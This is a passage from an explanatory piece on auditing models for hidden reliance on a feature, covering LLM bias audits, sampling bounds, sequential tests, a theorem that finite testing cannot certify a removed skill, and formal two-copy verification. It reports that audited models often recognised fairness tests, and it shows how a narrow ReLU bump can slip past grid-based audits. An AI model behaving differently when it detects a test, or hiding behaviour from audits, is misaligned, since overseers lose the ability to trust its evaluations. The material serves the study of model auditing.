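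In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran reported in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that no demographic gap survived correction for multiple comparisons. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated candidates, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates against each other. In hiring decisions, the gap between Black- and White-sounding names was −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.2.

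These prompts were deliberately minimal, so the result agrees with the first half of Karvonen and Marks's finding, that models show little bias on simple prompts. It leaves open whether adding company details would reveal a gap in newer models.

Vohra and Ravikiran also say how large an effect they could have missed. With extra data, they ruled out a hiring penalty of more than 0.052 places in a ranking of four candidates. They could not rule out penalties of up to 0.132 places for lending and 0.232 for triage, both larger than the 0.067 that an earlier study reported.

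The models often recognised the tests. They always ranked four candidates equal when the applications differed only in name, and when asked about the purpose of such requests, they described a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties may reflect identical content rather than recognition of a test. The ties don't show how the models would treat candidates whose qualifications differ, so the main ranking results come from a disguised version that mixed candidates of different quality. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that passing in one format does not certify a model for the other formats in which a company might use it.

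Passing a test on one question doesn't show that a model would pass on another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Given the same CVs, the models were on average about 14% more likely to hire women than men, but most of them suggested lower pay for women. An audit of hiring decisions alone would have missed the pay bias against women.

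### How many clean swaps are enough

Suppose a tester draws n images at random, swaps the tag in each, and sees no change in any score. Let p be the share of all images from that source whose score would change. Each draw misses those images with probability 1 − p, so the chance of n clean results is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

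p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 clean swaps, for example, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the tag affects at most 0.3% of images. If it affected more than that, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely. The tag may still affect some images, and the result puts no limit on how large those changes are.

Model E's score changes on 1 image in 10,000, so it usually survives a test of ordinary size.

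| Clean swaps | 95% bound on the share of images affected | Chance that model E passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.005% |

A tester who wants a 95% chance of catching model E needs about 30,000 swaps. If the flag appeared on one image in a million, the tester would need about 3 million swaps for the same chance.

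Model E satisfies approximate non-use with δ = 1/10,000, but a tester who required no changes in 30,000 swaps would fail it 95% of the time. The tester can allow for a few changes, but this weakens the bound to about 4.7/n after one change in n swaps and 7.8/n after three. Three changes in 30,000 swaps, the expected number for model E, give a bound of 2.6 in 10,000. A tester can establish a given bound with a reasonable number of swaps only if the true rate is well below it.

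The rule also requires independent draws. Gao and colleagues used each of 6,006 job postings for four pairs of applicants, and adjusted their margins of error because pairs that share a posting tend to give similar results. If something in the posting triggers the bias, four pairs may provide little more evidence than one.

The same reasoning applies to prompts. Testing 10,000 CVs under one company description gives a sample size of one for descriptions. Even if a tester drew three descriptions at random and found no bias under any of them, the exact formula with n = 3 shows that up to 63% of descriptions could still trigger it.

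### Why the bound covers only the sampled source

In the derivation, p is a share of the images from the source. If another hospital puts the rare flag on 1 image in 100, model E's rate there is 1%, whatever the tester found at the first hospital.

A weaker bound sometimes holds at a new hospital. If no kind of image is more than five times as common there as in the tested data, the affected share is at most five times the original bound. This doesn't work if the new hospital has images that the original source never produces. Model C, which takes the majority of tag, contrast and border, would pass 30 million swaps at the original hospitals because contrast and border always agree there. If a new scanner made them disagree, the tag would decide the model's output.

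The bound assumes that inputs are drawn at random, so it also doesn't hold when someone chooses them. It doesn't cover a patient with the rare implant, or an applicant who has found a phrase that makes the model react to names.

### Tests that stop early or chase failures

The 3/n rule assumes that the tester fixes n in advance. Many testers watch results arrive, stop when the results look convincing, and test more where something seems wrong. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives bounds that stay valid under both habits. Asiaee developed them for experiments that change a network's internal values, but they apply to any test whose result is a number between 0 and 1. For a swap test, the result can be 1 if the score changes and 0 if it does not.

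Stopping early is a problem because each look at the data is another chance to be misled. A *confidence sequence* solves it by giving an interval after every test such that, with 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true rate. The simplest version divides the 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points. After n tests it uses a share

eₙ = 0.05 × 6/(π²n²),

and these shares add up to exactly 0.05 over all n. The interval extends on each side of the observed average by

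√( ln(2/eₙ) / (2n) ).

After 1,000 tests this is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for a similar interval with n fixed in advance. Both are far wider than the 0.003 from the 3/n rule because they allow for the greatest variation that results between 0 and 1 could have, even when every result is zero and there is no variation.

A second version adapts to the observed variation by means of imaginary bets. For each candidate rate m, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against m being the true rate. After a result y, the capital is multiplied by

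1 + λ(y − m),

where the gambler chooses λ from the earlier results. If m is the true rate, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester therefore rules out every m for which it does.

With clean swaps, y is always 0. Asiaee limits λ to between −1/2 and 1/2, so the capital grows by a factor of at most 1 + m/2 per swap and reaches 20 after n swaps when m is about 6/n. After 1,000 clean swaps, the test rules out rates above roughly 0.6%. This is twice the fixed-size bound, a modest loss of precision in exchange for being free to stop at any time.

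In one experiment, Asiaee tested whether 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small recover at least 90% of the model's normal behaviour on a grammatical task. Confirming this took 102 runs with betting, compared with 1,875 for the simpler version.

To look for failures without biasing the estimate, the tester draws a fraction *a* of the tests from areas where they suspect a problem and the rest from the original source. They then weight each result by the test's probability under the original source divided by its probability under this mixture. The weight is at most 1/(1 − *a*), which limits how much any single result can affect the estimate.

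Suppose a tester of model E suspects the rare flag and draws half the images from a collection of flagged ones. The first change then appears after about two swaps on average instead of 10,000. Flagged images make up just over half of the tests, and each gets a weight of about 0.0002, so the weighted average is the correct rate, 0.0001. A tester who only wants to refute strict non-use can stop at the first change and needs no weights.

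The method requires the tester to think of the flag, know how common flagged images are, and choose the mixture before seeing the next result. Focusing on likely failures can also make a good model slower to confirm. In one of Asiaee's experiments, confirming a high score took 131 runs, compared with 64 for ordinary random sampling.

The answer still depends on the choice of source. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a compressed version while swapping internal values between images. The two networks agreed in 98% of tests when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 56% when the chance was 50%.

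### Why testing cannot prove that an ability is gone

Sampling leaves a small uncertainty no matter how many swaps the tester runs. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha proved in *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (October 2026) that, for continuous inputs, choosing the inputs cleverly, for example on a fine grid, cannot avoid this uncertainty.

Their theorem concerns developers who edit a network to remove a skill, so that one of its outputs should never exceed zero in a given region of inputs. It covers every deterministic procedure that runs the network on finitely many inputs and then approves or rejects it, including procedures that choose each input based on earlier outputs. If such a procedure approves any network that lacks the skill, it also approves one that still has it.

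The proof uses a *ReLU*, the commonest unit in neural networks, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Three of them can make a narrow bump:

bump(x) = β [ ReLU(x − c + w) − 2 ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w) ].

This function is zero up to c − w, rises in a straight line to βw at c, falls back to zero at c + w, and stays there. The argument then has four steps:

1. Run the test procedure on a network that truly lacks the skill, and record every input it tries.
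2. Pick one input variable x and find an interval, from c − w to c + w, that contains none of the recorded values of x. There is always such an interval, because finitely many values leave gaps.
3. Add the bump to the network's output, with β large enough to bring the skill back near c.
4. Run the procedure again. The bump is zero at the first input, so the answer is the same as before. The procedure therefore chooses the same second input, and so on, until it reaches the same verdict.

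The same trick defeats a swap test. Let x be the brightness of a background pixel, from 0 to 1, and suppose a model has the score

s + ReLU(bump(x) + t − 1), with c = 0.55, w = 0.04 and β = 10.

The second term is zero without the tag and equals the bump with it. The bump reaches 0.4 at a brightness of 0.55, but a tester who swaps the tag at brightness levels of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 sees no change. A finer grid would reveal that this model uses the tag, but it would miss a model with a narrower bump between the new grid points.

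The theorem does not apply when the tester can run every possible input. The six binary features of the example models give only 32 pairs of images that differ only in the tag, so checking every pair can establish or rule out strict non-use. The number of possible real images is also finite, but even 100 pixels with 256 levels each give about 10²⁴¹ images, which is far too many to test.

The theorem also doesn't cover two kinds of tester. One chooses inputs at random, so the bump can't be placed in advance to avoid them. This tester can get a bound like 3/n but can't prove that the model ignores the feature. The other examines the network's weights, where the three ReLUs would be visible.

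Worst-case theorems often rely on networks that nobody would build, so Uddin and colleagues searched for the same failure in small networks that they had trained normally and then edited. It appeared in none of the 160 networks with two or three inputs and in three of the 160 with four or five. All three had passed a full grid of tests and 1,000 random ones, but for each, a solver that used the network's weights found an input on which the skill survived.

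So the failure can occur without anybody planning it, at least in very small networks. But the regions where the skill survived were tiny. None of two million further random inputs fell in them, so by the 3/n rule they filled at most 1.5 millionths of the input space. Such a region matters only if real inputs fall in it or somebody has a reason to look for it.

### Two copies of the same network

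A tester with access to the weights can ask about all inputs at once. Strict non-use compares two runs of the model, so the trick is to join two copies of the network into one larger problem. The copies share every input except the tag, which can take the value t in one and t′ in the other:

N₁(w, t, t′) = f(t, w) and N₂(w, t, t′) = f(t′, w).

The model satisfies strict non-use exactly when N₁ and N₂ are the same function, so verification software can address whether the model ignores the tag by checking the two networks for equivalence.

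Model E shows how a solver might do this. With binary inputs, its score equals s + 0.4 ReLU(t + r − 1). In each copy the ReLU is either on or off, and once both states are fixed, both scores are linear. Suppose the ReLU is on in the first copy and off in the second. The scores then differ by 0.4(t + r − 1), which is at most 0.4, reached at t = 1 and r = 1. The solver returns two flagged images that differ only in the tag, however rare the flag is in the data.

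For model D, which uses the contrast instead of the tag, the solver proves that no such pair exists. For model C, it returns a pair in which contrast and border disagree. No hospital produces such images, so to check non-use on the data, the tester would have to restrict the solver to realistic inputs. Here that means adding the constraint k = h, but nobody can write down such a constraint for real X-rays.

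Uddin and colleagues used two copies to measure *certified influence*, the largest change in output that the forbidden input can cause. The solver looks for a pair of inputs whose outputs differ by more than a set amount, and repeating the search with different amounts narrows down the maximum. In one toy network, an edit reduced the influence from 22 to less than 0.001. In another, an edit provably removed the skill, but the influence fell only from 63 to 10. The output stayed below zero throughout the region but still depended heavily on the forbidden input.

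### How hard the question is

The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. With 100 ReLUs in each copy, there are up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 10⁶⁰. Good solvers avoid examining most of them, but *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, September 2026) showed that no method is likely to be fast on every network, because deciding strict non-use for ReLU networks is *co-NP-complete*. A "no" answer can be proved with one pair of inputs that give different outputs, which is easy to check. But a method that quickly settled every case would also quickly solve many other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

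The proof starts with a logical formula made of m clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to be true. Wurm builds a ReLU network that counts how many clauses an assignment satisfies, subtracts m − 1 and applies a final ReLU. If no assignment satisfies all m clauses, the output is 0 everywhere, so the network ignores all its inputs. If some assignment does, the output reaches 1. Deciding whether the network ignores its inputs is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution.

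This describes the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Wurm makes a more practical objection, that a trained model shouldn't be required to show exact independence. If the feature correlates with anything in the training data, training will usually leave some trace of it in the weights. The model then fails the exact test, typically by an amount too small to matter.

Wurm suggests comparing the set of outputs the model can give for one group of inputs with the set for another. Every output in one set should be within a tolerance of some output in the other. This is probably harder to check than exact independence, because it requires finding a match for every output. It is also the wrong test for a tag. Model B can produce the scores 0, 0.4, 1 and 1.4 both with and without the tag, so the sets match perfectly even though every swap changes the score.

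A simpler relaxation suits the tag better. The tester keeps the two copies and asks whether |f(t, w) − f(t′, w)| ≤ ε for every w, t and t′. Wurm's general argument about such "for all inputs" questions also covers this one, so the problem is still in co-NP with the tolerance added. Certified influence is the smallest ε for which the answer is yes.

It can still be reasonable to require exact independence when someone has deliberately cut the connection to the input. After Uddin and colleagues edited a small transformer, the certified influence of the forbidden input was exactly zero.

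### What size of network verifiers can handle

That tiny transformer represented each word with eight numbers and read sequences of six words. The exact solver took 40 seconds to check a one-head version of this size for all sequences, and 230 seconds when the check also allowed small changes to the numbers representing the words. With twelve numbers per word and the same changes allowed, the solver exceeded the 300-second limit.

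*Bound propagation* can be used in more cases than exact methods, but it is less precise. It passes upper and lower limits through the network layer by layer, so it never proves a false claim but can fail to prove a true one. Uddin and colleagues used it to certify an edit to a standard two-layer transformer with 64 numbers per word. But the certificate covered only disturbances of up to about 0.009, while the smallest change from one word to another was 2.94, about 324 times as large. The certificate therefore doesn't cover replacing even a single word, as a name swap does.

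Verifiers can handle networks for small images if the region of inputs being checked is also small. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for parts of image classifiers that reproduce the whole network's output to within a tolerance. They used two linked copies and α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier based on bound propagation. Of the parts they found by checking only sampled images, 9.5% to 46.5%, depending on the dataset, stayed within the tolerance for every slightly altered version of those images. All the parts they found using the verifier did. Finding one verified part took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second using samples.

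A similar two-copy check could show that swapping the tag changes the score by at most ε for every image close to a tested X-ray. This would rule out narrow bumps near those images. It would not cover an X-ray that looks quite different, and the tester would still need the 3/n rule to say what share of future images has the same property.

Verification software is improving steadily. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first in July 2026. The benchmarks included classifiers for small photos and a vision transformer. Each tool ran on one rented machine and had at most six hours to answer all the questions in a benchmark. A typical question concerns a small region around one image. This year's new standard format also allows questions about several networks at once, which the two-copy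 test needs and the old format could not express. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

A proof about a network may also not hold exactly for the program that runs it, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic and computers round their results. Uddin and colleagues put the rounding difference at about 10⁻¹³ for their models, and constructed a claim that the solver proved but the running program violated by about 10⁻¹⁶. They therefore proved many of their claims with a small margin. When proving that a model ignores a feature, a tolerance slightly above zero serves the same purpose.

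None of these methods can prove that a language model with billions of parameters, or a large X-ray classifier, ignores a feature on every input. For models of that size, the proof has to come from the design, for example from covering the tag area in every image before it reaches the model.
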